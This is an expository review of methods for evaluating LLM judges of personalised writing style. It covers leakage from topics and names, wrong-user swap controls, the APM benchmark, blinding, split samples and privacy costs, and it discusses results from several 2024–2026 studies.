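Even with neutral summaries, the judge in PersonalBench accepted 22% of the unpersonalised posts, compared with 7% of real posts by different people. The generator had no information about the author's style, so it should have done no better than a stranger. The gap may arise because a neutral summary removes the author's wording but keeps the subject.

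The likely reason is the choice of reference post. Sawant doesn't explicitly state which real post the judge saw, but the paper's examples pair each summary with the post it summarises and label that post the reference. If the judge used the same post, every generated text had the same subject as its reference, while two real posts usually had different subjects. The instruction to ignore topic may not have fully cancelled that advantage.

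Another possible explanation is that the judge, which had to say whether the same person could plausibly have written both texts, accepts bland machine prose more readily than a stranger's strong personal voice. Comparing the same generated posts with a different post by the same blogger would test which explanation is right. If the 22% fell to about 7%, the shared subject was responsible. Until someone runs that test, the contrast method's 36% can't count as better than the real authors' 30%, because the shared subject may have raised the score for the generated posts but not for the real ones.

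The judge was also weak at detecting authorship. It rejected 70% of the real same-author pairs and 93% of the different-author pairs, so on an equal mix of the two it would be right about 61.5% of the time. Single blog posts are hard to judge because they average only 207 words. But since the judge usually fails to recognise the same author, its rejection of an imitation can't show that the imitation failed.

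All of these figures come from one experiment by one researcher. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), a workshop paper, reports the same scores for the same 1,000 texts, so it is not a replication. The two papers disagree on a detail of the method. According to the workshop paper, the generator got the five sample posts without an explicit instruction, but the prompt in PersonalBench includes an instruction to match the author's tone, vocabulary and punctuation.

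The blog posts are in English and date from 1999 to 2004. Both models have about 32 billion parameters, and Sawant ran them in a compressed form on a single desktop-class chip. Nobody compared the judge's answers with people's. A stronger judge might write more consistent lists of traits and recognise more of the real pairs. But a contaminated prompt might affect it just as much, since the author's words would still be in the draft and a stronger judge may be better at noticing them.

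### Two questions in one call

If a judge answers in one call whether Dan wrote a draft and then whether the draft has his traits, its first answer can influence its second, because everything a language model has already written affects what it writes next. A judge that decides Dan wrote the draft because of a copied phrase may then also find his traits in it, so the leak would affect both scores.

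Sawant separated the calls for this reason but gives no figure for the effect. The separation also kept the reference post out of the call that checked traits, so the judge could not base a yes on phrases shared with that post.

Measurements of the effect come from other kinds of judging. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. However, GPT-4 might also have given the two qualities similar scores in separate calls.

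Changing the order of the questions gives cleaner evidence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rated coherence first, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with those of experts. When it rated coherence third or fourth, the correlation was 0.359 or 0.368. Answering other questions first apparently reduced its agreement with the experts slightly.

Researchers who study essay marking call a related problem the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences the marks for its separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) studied this effect in 12 LLM judges by estimating how far their marks for different qualities still moved together after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. In an exploratory test, marking each quality in a separate call halved the effect. The paper found no credible evidence that LLM judges had a stronger halo effect than trained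 human markers.

More recent judges also change their answers when they assess several things together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three models about 5,000 judgments to make on material such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. The models made the judgments once with the whole rubric in one call and once with a separate call for each criterion. Some verdicts change even when a judge repeats the same task, so the researchers also sent some of the whole-rubric requests a second time.

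| Judge | Verdicts that differed between whole-rubric and separate calls | Verdicts that changed when the same request was repeated | Accuracy with the whole rubric, compared with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points |

At least half of the changed verdicts could therefore be ordinary variation. On the texts that the judges assessed repeatedly, the researchers estimated that the set-up added 9.5 points of disagreement for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. Changes to the models may account for part of this added disagreement, because the separate calls came eight days before the others.

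Separate calls did not make the judges more accurate. Luna and Gemini did slightly better with the whole rubric, but their advantage came from one set of essays by language learners. Without those essays, none of the three judges was clearly more accurate with one method than the other. Separate calls are useful in a style test because they keep the scores independent, which matters if a researcher reports the trait match rate and the same-author rate as two pieces of evidence.

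Separate calls protect that independence only if no call sees an earlier answer. A program that revises a draft several times, for instance, might paste the judge's first score into the next prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the judge is given a text to rate from 0 to 5, along with a random low score presented as an earlier judge's rating. The random score contains no information about the text, so an independent judge should give the same rating with or without it. A style researcher could use the same design by telling the judge, at random, that an earlier check had or had not recognised Dan.

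### Names and repeated subjects

A judge may also have to pick out the user's real text, either to test the judge or to see whether a draft can pass for the user's work. Suppose most of Dan's ten sample emails mention Priya or the budget. One candidate says "priya has the q3 sheet" and the other is a generic reply about "the document". The judge can identify Dan's email by its topic without considering how he writes.

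Some prompts make this leakage easier by identifying the author. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) includes a verification prompt that gives the judge an author's name, some background information, five texts by that author and five by other people. The judge must decide whether the author wrote another text. The prompt tells the judge to disregard differences in topic, but the name and background are useful mainly for judging content. If the prompt mentioned that Dan managed a budget, an email about budgets would look like his whatever its style.

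Desai and colleagues' finding about reviews that cited the reviewer's own work shows how informative names and subjects can be. But those models had no samples of the reviewer's writing, and researchers have not settled how much names and subjects affect a judge that does have samples.

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) studies language models that simulate users talking to a film recommender. The researchers checked 100 responses that named films from the user's history, and in almost all of them the history contained the target title word for word. The simulated users therefore named a predictable set of films. Replacing the history with a short description of the user's taste raised the entropy of the titles, a measure of their variety, from 6.4 to 9.3, close to the 10.1 of real people.

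A description would likewise remove many names and titles from what a style judge sees, but it would also remove the sentences that show the user's habits. If the system worked from a similar description, the judge's description could also bring back the circularity that Sawant found.

The direction of the error depends on what the judge is comparing. If it compares Dan's real email with a draft, private details make the system look worse than it is, just as labels do. If it compares two drafts, the details favour a system that searches old messages for facts, as Gmail's "Help me write" does. A draft that mentions Priya and the right spreadsheet may well be more useful to Dan, but because of its content rather than its style.

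The error can also give a researcher too much confidence in the judge. A judge that only looks for Priya's name might pick out Dan's real emails almost every time. The researcher could then trust the same judge to compare two drafts that both mention her, where her name doesn't help tell them apart.

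## Whether judges interpret a user's history correctly

Leakage is a reason to show a judge less of a user's past, but a judge that sees none of it has to guess what the user wants. Early studies of personalisation often gave the judge a short persona instead, usually without checking whether that was enough. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested this by giving four models details such as a person's education, location, religion or personality traits, and asking which of two responses that person had given or preferred. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as confident. The table gives the results for GPT-4, the best of the four on average, on a task where guessing would score 50%.

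| Responses | Agreement with the real person | When confident | When not confident | Share of confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 46% |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 72.8% | 90.8% | 70.3% | 12% |
| Survey opinions | 63.5% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 16% |
| Reactions to upsetting news | 59.1% | 100% (4 cases) | 58.8% | 1% |

The Reddit result is misleadingly high because the right post often repeated a detail from the persona. If the persona mentions outdoor activities and one post says "I love hiking", the judge only has to match the two. Without the Reddit posts, GPT-4's average falls from 72.5% to about 65%.

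Dong and colleagues blame "persona sparsity", meaning that the details in a persona often have little to do with the question. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal what they like to drink. On 300 of the survey questions, a majority vote of three human annotators who saw the same personas was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The personas therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than the judge.

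The researchers also tested personas that gave only the person's religion. On the survey questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 63% to 59%. On the chatbot answers, it stayed at about 73%, because one answer was often plainly better and the judge could pick it without knowing anything about the person. A judge can therefore agree with users fairly often on such a test without using the persona.

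Asking for confidence helped GPT-4 to separate easy cases from hard ones, but keeping only the confident verdicts would discard 84% of the survey questions and 88% of the chatbot comparisons, and would leave the people who are easiest to predict. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey when it was confident (56.8%) than when it wasn't (57.8%).

The threshold of 80 has not worked well on newer models. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to judges from the Qwen3 family and found that it removed less than 0.32% of verdicts on any criterion, because the judges almost always reported at least 80% certainty.

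### Comparing with a real text instead

Salemi and colleagues cite the 2024 result as a reason to compare a draft with a reference text. The result supports this less than it seems to, because Dong and colleagues tested personas, not samples of writing. Ten emails by Dan contain much more evidence of how he writes than his age and religion do. The better argument for a reference text is that, unlike older texts, it shows what the user wanted to say on this occasion.

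The ExPerT method matches the points made in the two texts and checks whether each pair agrees in content and in style. In the best-performing version, a pair scores 1 if it agrees in both, 0.5 if in only one and 0 if in neither.

The recall R is the total divided by the number of points in the user's text, and the precision P is the total divided by the number of points in the draft. The final score is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the user's review makes four points and the draft makes five. Three of the draft's points match, two in both content and style and one in content only, for a total of 2.5. Then R is 2.5/4 = 0.625, P is 2.5/5 = 0.5 and the score is about 0.56.

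With Gemma 2 27B, ExPerT's step-by-step score agreed with people's choices 74% of the time. Two simpler methods, in which the same model rates the draft against the reference, reached 69%. The test had only 100 pairs of drafts, so the difference is about five pairs. ExPerT's scores were also harder to inflate. Adding a sentence to each draft that declared it the best possible answer raised one of the simpler methods' scores by up to 24.3% but lowered ExPerT's by up to 43.2%.

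The method is seriously limited for judging style because it checks style only where two points match. A draft that sounds exactly like Dan but makes different points would score 0. The experiment also doesn't show whether a reference is better than history, since every method in it used a reference.

### A test with correct and faulty uses of history

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Sawant's PersonalBench, tests whether judges can tell when an assistant has used a user's history properly. Its 403 scenarios are invented conversations, averaging about 27 turns, that end with a request. Each comes with one correct response and one faulty one. The judge reads the conversation and a single response, then labels the response "right", "under" (it neglects information that applies) or "over" (it uses information that doesn't apply, or gives information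 too much weight).

There are three kinds of fault. In 130 scenarios the response fails to use relevant history, for example by recommending a gym's snack bar for a girl even though her mother has repeatedly mentioned the girl's severe peanut allergy. In 151 it uses history that doesn't apply. For example, a user who rents out a holiday home asks about a restaurant's cancellation policy as a diner, and the response brings up her own strict policy as a host. In the other 122 the response relies on the wrong information or weighs it wrongly. For example, a user first insists on online courses and later accepts partly in-person ones, but the response still recommends only online courses. Such a response relies too much on one fact and too little on another, so the researchers accept either "under" or "over".

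The benchmark tests the use of preferences and facts, not prose style. Liu and colleagues kept the two responses in each pair similar in style, accuracy and completeness. The benchmark is relevant to style judges because they must also decide which parts of a user's past apply, for example whether Dan's casual emails are a fair standard for his cover letter.

Two people judged 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models. The table shows the percentage of faulty responses that each recognised, and the percentage of correct responses that each wrongly called faulty.

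| Judge | Relevant history not used (36) | Inapplicable history used (40) | Misapplied history (24) | False alarms (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 94.4% | 62.5% | 83.3% | 4% |
| Person B | 94.4% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1% |

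The people each caught 34 of the 36 failures to use relevant history, and Kimi caught 23. A fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, also served as a judge and may have caught more than 23, but the published paper leaves out its individual results because of release restrictions. All five models are older than the Claude, Gemini and GPT models that Desai and colleagues tested, so the gap between people and models could be smaller now.

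Kimi recognised more uses of inapplicable history than either person did, but it was also much readier to find fault. A judge that answered "over" every time would recognise 67.7% of the faults in the full benchmark, slightly more than Kimi's 66.5%, but would reject every correct response. Qwen3-32B rarely objected to anything, so it raised few false alarms but missed about two thirds of the faults.

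Some of the labels used to score the judges may also be wrong. Two other people checked the faulty responses in 100 of the 403 scenarios and found that 12 did not contain the intended fault, so the researchers rewrote those 12. The other 303 scenarios were not checked in this way. At the same rate, about 36 of them would be flawed, so the results on the checked scenarios are safer to rely on.

### Reversed diagnoses and highlighted evidence

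Judges often noticed a problem with how a response used the user's history but mistook neglect for overuse. Across all five judges, 26.6% of the verdicts on responses that neglected relevant history were "over". The opposite mistake was much rarer. Some of these responses did contain a second fault that justified "over", but the rate was still 21.1% after the researchers removed every response in which either of two annotators saw such a fault.

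The researchers read the judges' explanations for all 173 reversed verdicts and found that each cited something real from the conversation but misjudged whether it applied, how widely or how strongly. This kind of error could do more harm than a missed fault, because a developer who trusted the verdict would make the assistant use less history when it should use more.

Pointing out the relevant turns in a long conversation helped the judges only a little, which suggests that overlooking those turns was not their main problem.

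| Judge | Faults recognised, no history | Full history | Full history with relevant turns highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.4% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

All four judges were worse at deciding what a preference meant for the response, such as how strongly it should count or whether it carried over to a different kind of task, than at identifying whose preference it was, when it applied or which occasion it was for. Kimi's recognition was 58.8% on the first kind of question and 72.9% on the second.

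Changing the prompt mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient. When Kimi had to list the relevant evidence before its verdict, it recognised 71.0% of faults but wrongly flagged 29.0% of correct responses. When it had to fill in a table of which facts applied, the figures fell to 60.3% and 16.1%.

### What the responses give away

In the no-history results, judges found a surprising number of the faults from the request and the response alone. Kimi recognised nearly as many faults without the conversation as with it. Some faults are visible in the wording, as when a response mentions a strict deadline and then gives advice that ignores it. Without any history, the five judges together recognised 70.9% of the responses that played down an important fact in this way. They recognised only 31.7% of the failures to use relevant history, since a response that never mentions the user's peanut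 allergy looks normal without that history.

Recognition rates alone understate how useful history is, because a judge without history also rejects many correct responses. A stricter measure counts a pair only if the judge accepts the correct response and recognises the fault in the other. The researchers applied this measure to a separate sample of 50 scenarios.

| What the judges saw | Pairs judged correctly | False alarms |
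|---|---|---|
| No history | 38.8% | 20.8% |
| Full history | 64.0% | 12.4% |
| History without the relevant turns | 19.6% | 67.6% |
| History without as many unrelated turns | 60.8% | 14.4% |

Random verdicts would get about 14% of pairs right, so judges can get part of the answer from the responses alone, but the history helps considerably. Judges did worse with a history that lacked the relevant turns (third row) than with no history, because the correct response then seemed to refer to made-up preferences. The same could happen to a style judge that sees only Dan's casual emails, though nobody has tested this.

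Judges did much better when they saw both responses together. They picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. This is encouraging for style tests that compare two drafts, but the researchers did not repeat the side-by-side test without the user's history, so some of the 89.0% may come from clues in the responses rather than the history.

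### Where history improves predictions

Other studies give the judge a person's past decisions and ask it to predict the next one. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators for *PersonaJudge*, a SIGDIAL paper. Each annotator read pairs of chatbot replies and chose the more helpful or less harmful one, or "neutral". The judge then received up to eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted their verdicts on other pairs.

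Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight past judgments and the annotator's spoken reasons for them did best of the 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information. Its accuracy rose 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and 5.8 points on helpfulness. The average gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points. Adding records of the annotators' clicks and reading times to their judgments made the predictions worse.

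Some of the benefit came from using the annotator's own judgments, which gave accuracy 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than using someone else's. Still, the judges were not reliably better than a rule that always predicts an annotator's most common answer. On pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges were right about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that predicting the majority's answer would always be wrong on these pairs, but random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time.

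A judge can also learn from a user's history how strict that user is. Hirota and colleagues had experts score business ideas based on patents, and gave each judge examples of past scores by either the same expert or other experts. The examples always came from other patents, to prevent the leakage described in the previous section. In one case, a strict expert gave an idea 2 out of 5 for innovation. The judge with that expert's past scores also gave it 2, while the judge with other experts' scores gave it 4, although both described the idea in much the same way. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the expert's own scores raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.19 to 0.40 for user need and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size, but lowered it from −0.03 to −0.12 for competitive advantage.

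*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned past choices into written preferences. A model explained why an annotator might have preferred each chosen answer, and the method kept the set of explanations that best reproduced the annotator's choices. The judge then applied each explanation separately and took a majority vote. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy on creative writing rose from 61.5% to 73.7%. Three other judges gained 5 to 8 points on writing but 9 to 12 on mathematics, where personal taste should matter less. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the voting, or from explanations that describe good answers in general.

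Several studies of search and recommendation also suggest that relevant information about users can help a judge. In *As It Was*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2026) gave a judge of Spotify search results a summary of how users had responded to similar searches. Its rank correlation with user preferences improved by about 5%, and its correlation with human ratings in five languages by 15%, though agreement remained moderate. The summaries combined many users' responses, so they show what people usually mean by a search, not what one person likes. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used individual histories and found that a written profile based on what someone had listened to worked at least as well as the raw history. This suggests that a short description can be useful if it comes from relevant behaviour, which Dong and colleagues' personas mostly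 did not. *Bespoke* (2025), a benchmark for personalised search assistants, reports that a judge agreed better with people when it also saw feedback written by human annotators.

These results are consistent with PersEvalBench, where the full history also beat no history, but the judge's task differs between the studies. An expert's past scores are examples of what the judge has to predict, so it can copy the expert's strictness without understanding the reasons for it. In PersEvalBench, the judge has to work out whether something the user once said still applies and how much it should count. The standards differ too, since a gain of a few points over a judge with no history is a success in the study of expert scores, while PersEvalBench compares judges with people who catch nearly every neglected preference.

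Dan's emails are a different kind of evidence because they are samples of his writing, not his verdicts on other people's drafts. In the ten-blogger test by Habib and colleagues, writing samples greatly improved accuracy. That result is more direct evidence that history helps with style than any study of past choices.

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to learn a user's standards from such writing. They argue that a fixed prompt can't adapt to individual users. Their model reads some of the user's past texts, proposes yes/no rules, and keeps only those that the texts consistently satisfy. Training then rewards the model for rules that score the user's real text above imitations by other systems. This training addresses the weakness of Sawant's checklists, which barely separated a blogger's own posts from other people's.

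However, the first step can discard distinctive habits that appear only occasionally. At the strictest setting, it keeps a rule only if every text satisfies it. It would keep "avoids capital letters" for Dan but drop a rule about the rhetorical question he asks in one email out of five, even if his colleagues would recognise him by that habit.

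## Controls on what the judge is shown

A researcher can test whether a verdict depends on style or on leakage by keeping the drafts the same, changing one thing in the judge's prompt and checking whether the verdict changes.

### The wrong-user control

The wrong-user control replaces a user's history with another person's. If a system relies on something particular to the user, it should do worse with the other person's history. But the other person also writes about different things, so a drop in performance could just mean that the topics no longer match.

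*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the drop can be explained by topic. The system sorted news articles into 15 categories using six other articles from the same user's history. A small trained module compressed the six articles into eight vectors and passed them to Qwen2.5-3B, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers trained the system with each user's own history, then tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users, changing only the history. The last row of the table shows a separate system that had no history in training or testing.

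| History supplied | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.36% | – |
| Composite matched on topic | 78.44% | 0.9 |
| A similar user's | 75.78% | 3.6 |
| None (hidden during the test) | 74.54% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.24% | 10.1 |
| None (trained without history) | 77.09% | 2.3 |

The composite was an artificial history made of six of other people's articles. Each article had the same category as the one it replaced, and the set as a whole was close in content to the original. The composite worked almost as well as the user's own history. The 0.9-point difference may not be real, since one of the two methods for estimating the uncertainty gave a range of −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

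The researchers also tested the system with only the names of the six categories. The user's own category names scored 8.7 points higher than a random user's, which is 86% of the 10.1-point gap between full histories. Most of the apparent knowledge of the user could therefore have come from knowing which subjects appeared in the history.

More than three quarters of the 10.1-point gap between the right history and a random user's was damage from the wrong history, which left the main system 7.9 points below a system trained without history. Hiding the history from the main system also exaggerated the benefit of the right history, because that system had learned to expect one. The benefit measured this way was 4.8 points, compared with 2.3 against the system trained without history.

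Nearly all the test users had also appeared in training, so the system could have already learned about them. Romanova and colleagues therefore trained new systems on half the users and tested them on both halves. For users seen in training, scores were 3.2 points higher with the user's own history than with a similar user's. For new users, the difference was only 0.65 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.1 to 2.2. Substituting a random user's history still lowered scores for new users by 7.9 points. A random swap can therefore cause a large drop even when there is little evidence that a user's own history works better than a similar user's.

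In another test, the researchers permanently paired each user with a similar stranger's history and trained the system on these pairs. Its accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories, and fell to 76.1% when the researchers restored the users' own histories. The system may have learned to use the stranger's history to identify the user, or it may have learned from the topics in that history. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

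Romanova and colleagues tested a predictor rather than a judge. News categories are defined by topic, so the 86% figure doesn't carry over to style. The swap made almost no difference when they tried it on systems that write news headlines and titles for academic papers. But on the news category task, the histories ranked in the same order when the researchers put them into the prompt as plain text, which is how an LLM judge receives a user's emails. Accuracy was 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's.

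*PRIME* (2025) replaced users with others who ranged from very similar to dissimilar. Performance fell on every measure, and the paper takes this as confirmation that its system captures real personalisation. But the swap changed the system as well as the history, because it also replaced model weights trained separately for each user. *Less Is Personal* (2026) keeps the text generator fixed and replaces records from a user's history with other people's records on similar content. It also checks whether the matching procedure alone could create an apparent effect. Even so, the paper states that its comparisons do not identify a causal effect of user identity.

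### Swapping the samples a judge sees

A researcher runs the control by keeping the drafts fixed and changing only the writing samples in the judge's prompt. Suppose a judge compares a draft based on Dan's emails with a generic draft for each of many requests. The table gives the share of requests in which each of three hypothetical judges picks the draft based on Dan's emails.

| Samples in the judge's prompt | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
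|---|---|---|---|
| Dan's emails | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A stranger's emails on other topics | 74% | 52% | 50% |
| A colleague's emails on Dan's topics | 75% | 74% | 53% |

The judges look equally good when shown Dan's emails, but they differ when shown other people's. Judge A picks the same draft whoever's emails it is shown, so its choice must depend on something in the draft itself, such as its length or tone. Judge B makes the same choice when Dan's emails are replaced with those of a colleague who writes about the same things, so it probably matches topics. Only Judge C responds to something particular to Dan. That could be his style, but it could also be a phrase that the system copied from his emails or a name that his colleague never mentions.

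The swap can also make a good judge appear to fail. If everyone in Dan's office writes short, lower-case emails, a judge of style will rightly find that the draft fits his colleague too. The researcher therefore needs to choose a colleague who writes about the same topics as Dan but in a different style, and can use a style embedding to confirm the difference.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run this swap on a style judge. The closest is the test by Liu and colleagues in the previous section, but it examined preferences, not style, and deleted parts of a user's history without replacing them with another person's.

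Swapping the user's writing samples for a stranger's would help to interpret some well-known results. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, an LLM judge was 90% accurate at telling a user's real text from text that T5 XXL, an older model, had written for that user. Trained annotators were about 70% accurate. The judge may have recognised the user's style, or it may have picked whichever text sounded less like a machine. If its accuracy stayed near 90% with a stranger's samples, the second explanation would be right.

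Running the test with two users, Dan and Tom, removes much of the effect of quality. The system answers the same request once in Dan's style and once in Tom's, and the judge compares the two drafts twice, once with each man's emails. A judge of style should switch from Dan's draft to Tom's when Tom's emails replace Dan's. A judge that picks Dan's draft both times because it is better written will be right exactly half the time.

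A condition with no samples also helps. A prompted judge has no direct equivalent of the system trained without history, but the researcher can write a separate prompt that never mentions samples. Leaving a gap where the emails should be might confuse the judge, and the resulting errors would make the emails look more useful than they are. The researcher also needs to count answers such as "both" and "neither" separately, because a judge that abstains more often after a swap has not necessarily changed its preference.

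A judge's average over many users can be reliable even when its results for each user are not. Romanova and colleagues had about five test articles per user and found that differences between individual users were mostly noise. To claim that a judge works for Dan in particular, a researcher would need many requests answered in his style.

### Random preferences

The Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark shows the judge none of the user's history. Spohn and colleagues designed it to test whether a system can infer what style of reply a user likes. They simulate users whose prompts show traits such as enthusiasm or a lack of polish, then randomly decide what kinds of reply people with those traits prefer.

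A list of numbers **a** describes how each user writes. An entry is +1 if the user shows a trait, −1 if the user shows its opposite and 0 if neither applies. A table of random numbers **C**, with one row for each trait of a reply and one column for each trait of a user, turns this list into preferences:

**p** = **Ca**

If the entry pⱼ is positive, the user likes replies with trait j, such as persuasiveness. If it is negative, the user dislikes them. The judge reads a reply y and gives a score Jⱼ(y) from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows each trait. The reward is the sum of these scores, weighted by the user's preferences:

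r = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y)

The judge rates only how persuasive or casual a reply is. The researchers then calculate from that rating whether the reply suits the user, so the user's history cannot influence the judge.

A system that ignores the user has an average reward of zero under this scheme, however biased the judge is. The proof takes four steps:

1. Writing out the preferences gives r = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ(y), a sum with one term for each pair of a reply trait j and a user trait i.
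2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it is enough to find the average of each term Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ(y).
3. The researchers draw **C** without regard to the users, the prompts or the replies, and a system that ignores the user writes the same reply whatever **C** is. Cⱼᵢ is therefore independent of aᵢ Jⱼ(y), and the average of their product is the product of their averages, E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ Jⱼ(y)].
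4. The researchers draw **C** so that E[Cⱼᵢ] = 0, for instance by making plus and minus signs equally likely. Every term is then zero, and so is the total.

The judge's scores appear only in the factor that the zero multiplies, which is why their bias doesn't matter.

Suppose there is one user trait, enthusiasm, and one reply trait, persuasiveness. The user is enthusiastic, so a = +1, and C is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A system that ignores the user writes a reply that the judge scores 8 for persuasiveness. The reward is +8 if the user likes persuasive replies (C = +1) and −8 if the user dislikes them (C = −1). The average reward is 0, and it would still be 0 if an overgenerous judge gave the reply a 10.

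Suppose a system has learned what the user likes. It writes a persuasive reply that scores 8 when C = +1, and a plain one that scores 3 when C = −1. Multiplying each score by C gives rewards of +8 and −3, which average 2.5. Adding a point to every score changes the rewards to +9 and −4 but leaves the average at 2.5. But a judge that can't recognise persuasiveness might score both replies 6, and the average would be 0 even though the system wrote what the user likes. An average of zero can therefore mean that either the system or the judge has failed.

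The unpersonalised systems had average differences of only 0.01 and 0.02 points between two sets of their own replies. In a simpler check that reversed half the judge's trait scores at random, even replies that falsely implied knowledge of the user averaged 5.42, near the neutral value of 5.5.

The benchmark can also detect successful personalisation. The best method used a small classifier to infer the user's preference from earlier prompts and told Qwen3.5-27B to follow it. Its replies beat the unpersonalised ones for 1.79 times as many users as they lost for. When the researchers told the model the right preference, this ratio rose to 2.88, so much of the remaining difficulty was working out what users wanted. With four earlier prompts per user instead of two, the classifier's ratio rose from 1.79 to 2.21.

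The bias cancels only on average. In the example, a single draw of C gives +8 or −8. Spohn and colleagues averaged over ten random mappings, which leaves some chance variation. The proof also doesn't cover systems whose replies depend on C, so the judge's bias can still affect comparisons between personalised systems. If a judge reliably detects differences in formality but rarely detects differences in warmth, it will favour a system that is good at formality.

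The benchmark measures inferred preferences, not imitation. Dan's emails might be unpolished, and the random mapping might assign unpolished writers a preference for elaborate replies. A system that imitated Dan perfectly but had not learned the mapping would average zero, since the proof applies to any reply that doesn't depend on C. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote the users' synthetic prompts by adding traits to neutral ones.

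### Hiding the experimental condition

Blinding means the judge doesn't know which system or method produced a text. Litvak and Liu (2026) used it in *The Severance Problem*, which tested whether AI assistants give better personal advice when their prompt lists the kinds of things they don't know about the user, such as health, money and family. The judge, GPT-5.2, saw the user's question, the assistant's response, a full profile of the user and a list of facts that mattered. It did not see the assistant's prompt, because its categories resembled those in the profile and could have led the judge to favour responses that used them.

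Blinding a style judge means calling the drafts A and B, randomizing their order, and removing system names, filenames and introductions such as "Here's a version that sounds like you". Repeating the comparisons with the names restored shows whether the names change the verdicts, as in the label experiments described earlier.

Removing names doesn't hide clues in the text. Litvak and Liu told their judge not to count structural labels such as "STAKES:" when it listed what a response had flagged as unknown. That label is a heading from one of the assistants' prompts, so they apparently expected such headings to appear in responses. A style researcher can look for similar traces by asking another model to guess which system wrote each draft. A correct guess is a reason to check the drafts for headings and stock phrases, but it doesn't prove a leak, because a draft in Dan's lower case would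 look different from a generic one anyway.

Blinding can also hide information the judge needs. Litvak and Liu asked their judge how useful each response was given what the assistant had been told. Some assistants had no information about the user, but the judge saw the full profile in every case and had to guess how much of it the assistant knew. A researcher would create a similar problem by asking whether a draft made good use of Dan's emails without showing the judge which emails the system had.

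### Separate samples for the system and the judge

Suppose a system imitates a user, Dan, from ten of his emails. To keep copied phrases from counting as style, a researcher can split the emails into two sets, give one to the system and show the judge the other. The researcher can also run all four pairings of the sets and measure how much the judge rewards copying by comparing its scores when it sees the same emails as the system with its scores when it sees different ones.

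| | Judge sees set 1 | Judge sees set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System saw set 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| System saw set 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The average score is 0.705 when the system and the judge have the same emails and 0.565 when they have different ones, so sharing the emails adds 0.14. One set of emails might be easier to imitate or might lead to higher scores from the judge, but testing all four combinations means these differences affect both averages equally and don't change the 0.14.

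The two sets need a similar mix of emails. If set 1 contains notes to friends and set 2 contains messages to clients, a system that saw set 1 will write casually and match set 1 better. The gap between how well it matches each set would then reflect a real difference in style as well as copying.

Separate samples also don't remove names and subjects that recur throughout Dan's emails, such as Priya and the budget. Email replies often quote earlier messages, so the same sentences can end up in both sets. Researchers can find these duplicates and repeat the analysis without them. When Romanova and colleagues removed the 9.7% of test articles that most resembled something in the user's history, the advantage of that history over a similar user's barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.7 points, so near-duplicates did not explain it.

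### The privacy cost of showing history

All of these controls except APM require real samples of a person's writing. Ten of Dan's emails reveal information about him and his colleague Priya, who may not know that a researcher is sending them to a language model. Removing the names doesn't make the emails anonymous, because their style and subjects can still identify the writer, as they did in Desai and colleagues' tests.

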